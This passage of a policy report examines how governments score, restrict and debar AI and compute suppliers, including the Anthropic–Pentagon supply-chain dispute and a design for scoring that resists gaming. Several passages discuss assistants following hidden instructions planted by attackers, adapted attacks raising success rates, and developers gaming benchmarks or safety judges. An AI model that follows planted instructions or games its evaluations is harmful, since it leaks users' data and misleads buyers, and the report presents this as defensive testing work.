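British buyers can exclude a supplier that isn't on the list from their own tender if a ground for exclusion applies, but they must then notify the review service. They can also set conditions that every bidder has to meet, and one council used this power to require a minimum rating.

Cambridgeshire County Council sought firms to care for adults in their homes under an arrangement that could last ten years and was worth an estimated £928 million. Firms had to be rated "Good" or better by the Care Quality Commission, England's care inspectorate. Gowling WLG's *Procurement Act 2023 Limitation* (2026) describes a challenge by Verity Healthcare, which didn't have that rating and argued that the condition was disproportionate. The High Court didn't decide the point because Verity had sued too late. The deadline was 30 days from when a reasonably diligent bidder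 ought to have known about the condition, which the court took to be the day the council published the tender. Verity would have missed the deadline by a day even if the 30 days had started when its director first logged in.

The cut-off therefore stood, but only because nobody challenged it in time. A ministry could set a similar cut-off using an AI rating if it could show that the condition was proportionate. That would be fairly easy for a test of the product it was buying, such as one measuring the share of hidden instructions that an assistant resists. It would be harder for a company's overall grade in the AI Safety Index, because the company's positions on AI policy affect the grade but have little to do with whether its assistant leaks files.

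A condition like this can be harsher than a debarment. The council's arrangement could last a decade, more than three times the usual American debarment term. A firm that later improves can join only if the arrangement reopens to new suppliers. A buyer who sets a cut-off should make sure the arrangement reopens, because otherwise firms below the cut-off will have much less reason to improve.

### The World Bank's conditional release

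The World Bank lends money to governments, which use it to hire contractors for roads, hospitals and other projects. The Bank can bar a contractor from this work for fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstructing its investigators. A Bank official called the Suspension and Debarment Officer reviews the evidence and proposes a penalty. The contractor can accept the penalty or contest it before a separate Sanctions Board.

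The Bank's usual starting point is *debarment with conditional release* for a minimum of three years. After that, the company stays excluded until another official, the Integrity Compliance Officer, is satisfied that it has met the conditions, which typically include setting up a working compliance programme. Under a 2010 agreement, several other development banks also recognise debarments of more than a year.

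Conditional release solves the problem with the American debarment term, which ends on a set date whether or not the company has changed. If an agency debarred Brackwater for three years, the company could wait out the term and return with the same flaw. Conditional release gives it a reason to repair the assistant early, because a later repair means a longer exclusion.

Conditions for readmission are in effect another set of indicators, and companies can game those too. A consultant can write a compliance programme just as easily as a safety framework. Small firms may also remain excluded because they can't afford the programme, even if their conduct is now good. For an AI supplier, a narrow condition tied to the original failure would probably be cheaper to meet and harder to fake than a general overhaul of its governance.

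### When barring a supplier pays

In *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (2017), the economists Emmanuelle Auriol and Tina Søreide examine the tradeoff between deterring misconduct through debarment and losing competition when a firm leaves the market. They also discuss dominant firms, which a buyer can't credibly threaten to bar.

The deterrent works through the business that the supplier would lose. Hiding a flaw doesn't pay if

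$$G < p \, q \, T \, \pi$$

where $G$ is what the supplier saves by hiding the flaw, $p$ is the chance that someone discovers it, $q$ is the chance that the buyer then really does exclude the supplier, $T$ is the length of the exclusion in years, and $\pi$ is the supplier's yearly profit from the buyer. (This ignores the fact that profits lost later matter less than profits lost now.) Suppose Brackwater earns $2 million a year from government, the usual term is three years, and the chance of discovery is 25%. If exclusion is certain to follow, the expected loss is $1.5 million, enough to stop Brackwater from hiding a flaw that would cost $1 million to fix. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the government would go through with it, the expected loss drops to $300,000 and hiding the flaw pays.

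A longer exclusion looks like a stronger threat because $T$ goes up. But it also hurts the buyer more, so $q$ may go down, and a supplier that knows it is indispensable will give more weight to $q$.

The cost to the buyer depends heavily on how many suppliers are left. Imagine that $n$ firms bid for a contract, that their costs are spread evenly at random between $1 million and $2 million, and that the cheapest wins at a price just below what its closest rival would need. The average price in millions is then

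$$1 + \frac{2}{n+1}$$

Losing one of ten bidders raises the price from about $1.18 million to $1.20 million, or less than 2%, while losing one of three raises it from $1.50 million to $1.67 million, or 11%. If one bidder remains, only the buyer's spending limit holds the price down. Bidders also collude more easily when there are few of them. If the offence was price-fixing, debarring everyone involved might leave nobody to buy from.

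Debarment is much easier to justify for compute providers than for frontier AI developers, because there are dozens of compute providers but perhaps only five to ten frontier developers in the US. A government that relies on one developer could gain bargaining power by paying each year to keep a second one ready. Most of the benefit would come from making the threat to switch credible, so that the government never has to do it.

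Debarment can protect the buyer even where it deters nobody, because a supplier can't leak files it never receives. The American counts record which suppliers went onto the list, but not what happened to them after their exclusion ended, so they can't show whether a company came back more careful, went out of business or reopened under another name.

### Lighter measures

If a buyer can't believably threaten to exclude a supplier altogether, a smaller penalty that it is willing to use may work better. It has several to choose from:

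| Measure | What the supplier can still sell | What ends it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Everything | A satisfactory reply | Works only if worse could follow |
| Probation | Everything | Keeping its promises for a set period | Somebody has to check the promises |
| Added monitoring | Everything, with more inspections | A run of clean checks | The buyer needs skilled inspectors |
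| Limits on certain uses | The product, without its riskiest functions | Passing a new test | The buyer's own staff may ignore the limits |
| Partial exclusion | Its other products | A fixed date or a new test | The same fault may affect those products |
| Full debarment | Nothing new | A fixed date or set conditions | Less competition |

Probation already exists in several forms. Under the World Bank's version, called conditional non-debarment, a company stays eligible as long as it meets certain conditions. American administrative agreements are similar, and British investigators can recommend a period of monitoring. These measures suit a company that has begun to fix the bad management behind its failure. They are little use against a flaw that could cause a disaster at any time, because the supplier keeps selling the product during probation.

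Limits on use suit AI products particularly well because the danger often lies in one function. The hospital could keep using Brackwater's assistant to read and draft email but stop it from sending attachments. Hidden instructions could then do much less damage, and Brackwater would lose some of its fee until it fixed the flaw. The buyer should enforce such a limit in its own software where it can, because someone in a hurry will use the function even if staff are told not to.

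The law also allows partial exclusion. An American debarment normally covers the whole company, but the official can restrict it to certain divisions or types of product. Britain's list has a column for the contracts a supplier is barred from on national security grounds. Governments have mostly used separate national security and supply-chain powers against technology companies. An agency could bar Brackwater from selling software that acts on its own while still buying its translation tool. It would first need to find out whether the two run on the same model, because a flaw in the model could affect both.

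Any of these measures can end with a test, but the buyer has to design it carefully. Suppose the ministry will restore the full assistant once it gets through 300 new, independent attacks without a leak. An assistant that still leaks 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. But if Brackwater can retake the test every week without changing anything, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The ministry should therefore require the company to explain what it has fixed before each new attempt, and make it wait longer after each failure.

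## Exclusions of AI and compute vendors so far

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which came first in every edition of the AI Safety Index. It used two laws about supply-chain risk, the danger that a supplier's product could be used to damage the system it goes into, rather than debarment, which would have given Anthropic notice and 30 days to reply. Governments have also restricted the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE without using debarment, and none of these exclusions, including Anthropic's, was based on a safety score.

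### The dispute over military uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar contracts, according to *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* (Tom's Hardware).

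Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibitions were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that the government makes military decisions and the law already limits them. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said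 it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. So the dispute was mainly about who should decide how the military uses Claude.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

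Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Both men gave the military up to six months to phase out Claude. That evening the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing programmes, announced that it was removing Anthropic from them, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*.

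### The government's reasons

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3 under two laws whose difference in wording later mattered a great deal. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that a person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one.

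A four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the case against Anthropic:

- AI models are hard to inspect and easy to manipulate, so a hostile supplier could hide biases or disable a model during an operation.
- Anthropic's terms restricted the military more than the law does.
- Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. Michael later explained that it had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called it in real time.
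- Anthropic had used private negotiations for public relations and become hostile in the press.
- One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

Michael gave a simpler version on television in November, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes. He said that the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons developers, so a tool they can't use to develop weapons is a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military faces uncertainty when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

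These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else. An army can't plan around a tool whose maker might refuse permission halfway through a crisis. Anthropic accepted this and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. These reasons are much weaker grounds for calling a company an adversary, or for stopping a contractor from using Claude in unrelated civilian work. Some of the memo was also wrong. Anthropic can't reach a model once it is running on military systems, and the government later stopped claiming otherwise. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the Pentagon's use of Claude in the operation.

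### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one in a California court over Section 3252 and one in the federal appeals court in Washington over Section 4713. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Trump and Hegseth orders and the Section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and hire other suppliers.

On April 8 the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during the US war with Iran. The court did not decide who was right, but agreed to hear the case quickly.

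Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27, and the Washington court ruled against it by two to one on September 25. They disagreed about more than the wording of the two laws:

| Question | Judge Lin | Washington majority |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes, Section 3252 is about covert sabotage | No, Section 4713 covers any manipulation |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once it is running, and the Pentagon tests each new version first | Yes, it trains the model and could change future versions |
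| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because contract talks had failed |
| Did Anthropic need a chance to reply beforehand? | Yes, the government showed no urgency | No, war was imminent, and a reply wouldn't have changed the decision |

Lin's finding on motive relied heavily on timing. The punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and Michael wrote his memo only after Hegseth had announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here," which is hard to reconcile with suspecting him of sabotage.

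She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. It had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but it discussed none in its memo or its letters to Congress. The Pentagon argued that ordinary purchasing decisions wouldn't keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin answered that the Pentagon hadn't raised this concern in the memo, and that the debarment rules already restrict most subcontracts above $45,000. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, so they might not have covered every use of Claude.

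ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington majority thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might add more. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does rather than why. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Lin's order describes one of these cases, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model.

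Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". A buyer can read a contract restriction and decide whether to accept it, but can't do that with a hidden backdoor. The majority's reading has few obvious limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by saying it will cut off customers who don't pay.

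Lin's argument about the right to reply is the more useful one for anyone designing an exclusion scheme. The memo's main claim, that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, was a factual mistake that a short letter could have corrected. The person who wrote the memo was also the Pentagon's negotiator in the contract dispute, although Pentagon regulations assign that risk assessment to the department's intelligence chief. If the Washington majority is right that no reply would have changed the decision, that is a reason to have someone else make it.

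Lin also relied on a case the Washington court had decided five weeks before its Anthropic ruling. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese technology company, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". As Lin describes the Hesai ruling, the government must normally notify a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer before applying such a label. Anthropic now argues that the Washington court's ruling against it conflicts with that court's earlier decisions on due process.

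### Where the case stands

After Lin's August ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Lin had struck down only one of the two designations, so the announcement did not necessarily defy the ruling. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, dates the announcement to September 3 and notes some disagreement within the administration about Anthropic.

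The surviving designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government or from contractors' other business. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The government asked the court on November 18 to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government since 2018.

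### What first place in the index was worth

Anthropic's case shows that a high safety ranking doesn't protect a company from exclusion on other grounds. Companies score higher on the index for limiting the harm their models can do, but the Pentagon objected to two of Anthropic's limits. Any rating that combines a supplier's caution with its usefulness to a particular buyer will have this problem, because the same refusal can raise the score for caution and lower the score for usefulness.

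OpenAI ranked second in the index and announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, so the exclusion doesn't show that the Pentagon excludes companies for being safe. It also doesn't show that Anthropic was right about autonomous weapons or that the index was wrong to rank Anthropic first. The index didn't measure whether Claude was reliable enough for war, and Anthropic's grade was only a C+.

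The effect on other developers may matter more. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A developer that heard this could reasonably conclude that setting usage limits would hurt its business and that criticising the customer would hurt it more. In April an industry source said that contractors feared being disqualified for their public stances rather than their work, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

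The cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, yet it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. But Lin had blocked the broadest measures after a month, so Anthropic's later success doesn't show what a full boycott would have done.

### Huawei, ZTE and DeepSeek

Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, and from contracting with companies that use it. Venable compares Hegseth's order to the second rule, which also covers a contractor's private business. But Congress had authorised the Huawei rule, while the government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order about contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Huawei also makes AI chips and rents out computing power, but Section 889 was written for telecommunications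 networks and does not address whether a cloud provider protects its customers' files.

Restrictions on DeepSeek began within weeks of its R1 model becoming popular in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data after finding the company's answers to its questions inadequate. Australia removed DeepSeek's products from government devices for security reasons, and several American states did the same. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended, then allowed them again about ten weeks later, after the company changed its privacy practices.

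| Exclusion | Ground | Published evidence | Chance to reply | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Pentagon | Its restrictions and its control over future models | A memo, released during the lawsuit | After the decision | A court ruling or a change of mind |
| Huawei and ZTE, US | Possible influence by the Chinese state | A 2012 congressional report with a secret annex | At hearings before the report | A new law |
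| DeepSeek, Italy | Data protection | The regulator's order | Before the order | Satisfying the regulator |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Data protection | The regulator's findings | While the regulator investigated | Fixing its privacy practices |
| DeepSeek, Australia | Risk to government data | A short official direction | None set out in the direction | Withdrawal of the direction |

South Korea's approach is the best model for a safety scheme. The regulator named a fault that the company could fix, and lifted the restriction once the company fixed it. Huawei can't get its exclusion lifted this way, because no improvement to its equipment would change where it is based or which laws apply to it. Such an exclusion may be justified if the danger is a foreign government's power over the company, but it gives the company no incentive to become safer.

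The closest thing to a safety score for DeepSeek came after the restrictions above were in place. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Brackwater's assistant has the same kind of flaw. A buyer could set a cut-off on such a test, and DeepSeek could try to meet it.

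The Supply Chain Security Act also has a more formal procedure than the one the Pentagon used against Anthropic. A council of federal agencies can recommend excluding a supplier. The supplier then normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, and officials must review any resulting order every year. The first order on the public list, issued in September 2025, barred products of the Swiss software company Acronis from intelligence agencies' purchases. The order didn't set out the evidence against the company.

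### Contract clauses that decide who can sell

A buyer can also exclude a supplier by requiring a contract term that the supplier won't accept. In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. In March the GSA proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies. Neither clause needs to name a company, and a supplier that refuses to sign can't easily sue over damage to its reputation, because nobody has called it an adversary.

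Clauses that require suppliers to allow any lawful use are fairer than a label in one respect, since every supplier sees the same condition in advance. But they can make products less safe. Suppose a ministry put such a clause in its contract for Brackwater's email assistant. Brackwater has disabled automatic forwarding of patient files because the assistant sometimes sends them to the wrong address. Forwarding is lawful, so the ministry could insist on it. A better clause would let a supplier restrict a use that tests show to be unreliable, and require it to disclose the restriction before the contract begins.

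In March 2026, California Governor Newsom ordered officials to draw up certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state, covering matters such as illegal content and bias. The order also lets California judge for itself whether a federal supply-chain label is justified. A certificate based on a company's description of its own policies would have the same weakness as a survey answer, so its value will depend largely on whether anyone checks that description.

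### Exclusion with few suppliers

When the dispute began, the Pentagon depended on Claude, which made exclusion awkward. Michael said in May that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", with only one AI supplier in place. He added that putting a model into classified systems takes far more than switching on a cloud service. The military kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. On March 5 its technology office gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

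The six-month delay weakened the claim that the danger was too urgent to give Anthropic a few days to reply, although a buyer may need that long to replace even a dangerous product. The Pentagon also kept the supplier it distrusted in its most sensitive work, which made sense only if it didn't expect sabotage. If it had expected sabotage, it should have cut off the riskiest uses first and let the harmless ones run longer.

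Exclusion is even harder when the supplier has something that nobody else offers. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using it around then, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". The government had good reason to want its own systems repaired. But other suppliers could see that the government would make exceptions for a company with a valuable enough product, which makes the threat of exclusion less credible.

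Excluding a vendor imposes switching costs on many other companies. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model to keep serving a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that the government had imposed significant compliance burdens on the wider industry. The costs were easier to measure for telecommunications equipment. Under a related programme, Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to help small American carriers replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment, but the estimated cost was almost $5 billion.

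A buyer should compare these costs with the harm that the replacement would prevent. Suppose Brackwater's leaks cost a ministry $40,000 a month and switching costs $300,000. If the new assistant never leaks, the switch pays for itself in seven and a half months. If it leaks half as much, that takes 15 months, and if it leaks just as much, the switch never pays for itself. With only two or three suppliers to choose from, the ministry should test the alternatives before it excludes any supplier.

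An excluded product can also reach a buyer through another company. The Pentagon got Claude through partners' platforms, and Google sells it through its own cloud. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises contractors to find out where they use Anthropic's products, directly or indirectly, because their contracts may require them to report that use and stop it. This is difficult when a supplier has built Claude into its software without making that obvious.

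DeepSeek is harder to exclude because anyone can download its models. Microsoft and Amazon both began offering R1 on their own clouds soon after its release. A government worried about data reaching China might reasonably allow these copies, because the data needn't pass through DeepSeek's computers. But running the model on American servers won't help if the government is worried that the model follows an attacker's hidden instructions.

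## Building a scheme that resists gaming and testing it

Suppose a health ministry wants to score its suppliers and exclude the unsafe ones. It spends $200 million a year with eight AI developers, including Brackwater, and 12 compute providers. It expects some of them to game the score, so it plans its defences before it announces anything:

| What the ministry does | Yearly cost | What else it gives up |
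|---|---|---|
| Visits each supplier four times a year without warning and checks 30 items drawn by lot from 120 | $480,000 | Scores depend partly on luck |
| Writes new attacks twice a year and never reuses them | $200,000 | Outsiders can't check a test until it is over |
| Audits one in four of the suppliers' claims | $400,000 | Honest suppliers spend time finding records |
| Tests a supplier again before excluding it | $240,000 | An unsafe supplier stays longer |
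| Counts actual harm separately from the score | $100,000 | Its best measure earns nobody points |

The prices are invented. They add up to $1.42 million, about 0.7% of what the ministry spends with these suppliers.

### Drawing indicators from a known pool

The ministry publishes 120 yes-or-no items for each kind of supplier, but doesn't say which 30 its inspectors will check on a given visit. If it published a fixed list of 30, suppliers could prepare for those and neglect everything else. If it kept all 120 secret, suppliers wouldn't know what it wanted and couldn't object to an unreasonable item.

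Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea of unpredictable scoring to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of the syllabus if they couldn't predict the exam. In their own model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for him, but his employer doesn't. If the employer announces a fixed rate for each task, the worker concentrates too much on the easy one. The employer can do better by choosing at random between two pay formulas, one favouring each task, and revealing which one applies only after the work is done.

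Choosing at random which work earns points leads a supplier to spread its effort only if it dislikes risk. Suppose a supplier has 100 hours to divide between patching and access controls, and a coin toss will decide which one earns points. Spending every hour on patching earns 100 points or nothing, while an even split guarantees 50, so a cautious supplier will split its time. But if it gets 10% more done in an hour of patching than in an hour on access controls, a supplier that cares only about its average score will only patch, because that earns 55 points on average against 52.5 for the split.

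Brackwater might depend on the ministry for half its income, so it would probably spread its effort, but a giant developer that would hardly notice losing the contract might not. The ministry therefore also needs minimum standards, which work on suppliers that don't mind risk. Ederer and colleagues also point out that workers have to be paid for bearing risk, so cautious suppliers may raise their prices.

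The draw also makes individual scores less reliable. If the pass mark is 80%, a supplier that meets 85% of the whole pool will fail about 12% of single visits, and one that meets only 75% will pass about 32% of them. Averaging four visits cuts these errors to roughly 3% and 9%. The ministry should draw from the full pool every time, even though a supplier will not be tested on about a third of the items in a given year. If the ministry removed items it had already used, every supplier would know which 30 were left for the fourth visit.

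Hiding a test's weights may not help if the weights are poor. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. When the evaluator withheld the test items and their weights, scores moved closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few, depending on which abilities the weights rewarded. They offer this as a hypothesis because they set many features of the market by hand.

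The ministry also doesn't disclose which inspectors will come. VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022) describes an experiment with 3,700 junior officials in China, each of whom had two bosses. When the officials knew which boss would grade them, that boss scored them 0.22 points higher than the other did on a seven-point scale. When they didn't know, the gap almost vanished and colleagues rated their work slightly higher (5.34 against 5.12), apparently because they spent less time trying to please one boss and more time on the job.

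The research cited here on random and hidden measures gives the ministry only limited evidence. It consists of a theory, a simulation and an experiment on individual employees, none of which tests a random draw of indicators on real companies bidding for contracts.

### Visits without warning

The evidence on surprise inspections is better, although it comes from fish markets. Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish breeds. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomly varied how the government inspected street markets and sent people posing as shoppers to ask for hake. Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls selling it by 19 percentage points, compared with markets that had no inspections. In markets inspected on a regular schedule, the share was 6 points lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

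Inspecting twice a week seemed to work less well than inspecting once (7 points against 16), though that difference could also have been chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think sellers learned how to avoid fines from the frequent visits. Inspectors were lenient with anyone who claimed to have frozen the fish in August, before the ban, so sellers put fresh hake on ice and made that claim. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas either hid it or called it frozen.

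A Danish trial found no benefit from surprise inspections. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) randomly divided 23 public hospitals into two groups. Inspectors visited one group on the expected date and the other about three months early, checked 113 indicators, and found about 96% compliance in both. But the hospitals had agreed to take part on the understanding that nobody would publish the results or use them for accreditation, so they had little reason to make themselves look better for the inspectors. The ministry's suppliers would have contracts at stake, so Chile is the better guide.

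The ministry keeps to four visits a year and makes their timing hard to predict. If several suppliers start giving inspectors the same excuse, the ministry changes what inspectors accept as proof. It can also test a compute provider by renting machines under another name. All this needs a clause in the contract, because a data centre won't otherwise admit inspectors who arrive unannounced.

### Fresh tests

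Twice a year, testers write 300 new attacks for each type of product. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes testing every model at the same time on the same secret items and then discarding the items, so that nobody can learn from an earlier supplier's test. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) also proposes that everyone use the same test software and submit a frozen version of their model in advance. The ministry also borrows Arena's rule, so the frozen version must be the one its staff will use.

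Suppliers have to trust the tester when a test is secret. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) suggests a partial remedy. Before the test, the ministry publishes a *hash* of the questions and answers, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a word. When the ministry releases the used test, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that it didn't rewrite the questions to favour somebody. The hash doesn't show whether the questions were good, so an outside expert should also review them beforehand. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, arranges for a third party to audit its private questions, but acknowledges that secrecy doesn't prevent every form of gaming.

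The marking method may need to stay secret for longer than the questions. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses several AI models to judge whether answers are safe. MLCommons keeps the details confidential because a developer with copies of these models could use them to filter its own model's answers and get a perfect score even if some answers were still unsafe.

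Testing with new attacks can still make a product look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. In a preliminary study for *AILuminate*, the company PRISM Eval raised an attack's success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. The ministry therefore gives its testers another week to adapt their attacks to each product. It reports those results separately, since a supplier's result would otherwise depend on how well the testers did that week.

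Items in the 120-item pool also become less useful over time. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators to look for scores near the maximum, which can no longer separate good systems from better ones. When every supplier has passed an item for a year, the ministry tests for the same weakness in a new way. If they still pass, the ministry stops scoring the item and makes it a contract requirement with occasional spot checks, because suppliers might stop doing the work if it dropped the item altogether. If they fail, they had only learned to pass the old item, so the new one replaces it. The ministry changes at most a fifth of the pool each year so that it can still compare scores over time.

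### Minimums and bands

The ministry sets a minimum in each of four domains: product security, protection of stored data, handling of incidents, and control over who uses the service. It avoids adding more because every minimum gives a safe supplier another chance of failing by bad luck. If that chance is 5% in each domain and the errors are independent, a safe supplier has a $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%, chance of failing at least one. To keep the overall risk at 10%, the ministry must cut the risk in each domain to about 2.6%, which means collecting more evidence.

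The ministry publishes bands instead of ranks. *AILuminate* has five, from Poor to Excellent, but warns that a result's margin of error can span more than one band. The ministry would have the same problem with narrow bands. In a test of 300 attacks, an assistant that leaks 8% of the time will usually score between 5% and 11%. So the ministry uses only three bands for leaks: up to 1%, above 1% and up to 5%, and above 5%. If a supplier's margin of error crosses a boundary, the ministry runs more attacks before assigning a band.

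Bands hide real differences. An assistant that leaks 4.9% of the time gets the same public result as one that leaks 1.1%, and its maker has little reason to improve unless it can reach 1%. The ministry accepts this because exact ranks would mostly reflect luck. It still gives each supplier its own figure in private.

### Making false claims unprofitable

Suppliers also make claims that inspectors can't check on a visit, such as how quickly they told other customers about a breach. A false claim doesn't pay if

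$$F > \frac{G}{p}$$

where $G$ is the expected profit from the claim, $p$ is the chance of an audit and $F$ is everything the supplier loses if an audit exposes it. Suppose a false claim is worth $2 million. If the ministry audits one claim in ten, the penalty must exceed $20 million. If it audits one in four, $8 million is enough.

The 20 suppliers make ten claims each, and an audit costs $8,000, so auditing 50 claims instead of 20 costs an extra $240,000 a year. This is good value because more audits allow a smaller penalty to deter lying. A small company can't pay $20 million, and courts in some countries won't enforce a contractual penalty far out of proportion to the harm. If the most a supplier can lose is $5 million, the ministry has to audit more than 40% of its claims. The ministry could also reduce the number of points each claim earns to make lying less profitable.

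The sums get worse if the supplier can fool the auditor. Adapting the model from Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, lying and covering it up doesn't pay if

$$F > \frac{G - c}{p\,(1 - h)}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the cover-up and $h$ is the chance that it works. If a cover-up costs $200,000 and works half the time, the penalty must exceed $36 million with one audit in ten, or $14.4 million with one in four. A competent auditor can therefore be worth more than a bigger fine.

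Suppliers respond to how likely they think an audit is, so the ministry publishes how many audits it carries out. It chooses the claims to audit by lot after suppliers have signed them. Suppliers can correct mistakes without penalty before the draw, because honest ones might otherwise stop making claims for fear of an error.

### How often an exclusion would be wrong

Suppose four of the 20 suppliers are unsafe, and the score flags 80% of them and 10% of the other 16. On average, it would flag 3.2 unsafe suppliers and 1.6 safe ones. If the ministry excluded every flagged supplier, one exclusion in three would be wrong.

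A second check changes this a lot, but how much depends on whether it repeats the first one's mistakes:

| Rule for exclusion | Unsafe suppliers excluded | Safe suppliers excluded | Wrong exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one check | 3.2 | 1.6 | 33% |
| Fails two independent checks | 2.56 | 0.16 | 6% |
| Fails two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 2.56 | 0.8 | 24% |
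| Fails either of two independent checks | 3.84 | 3.04 | 44% |

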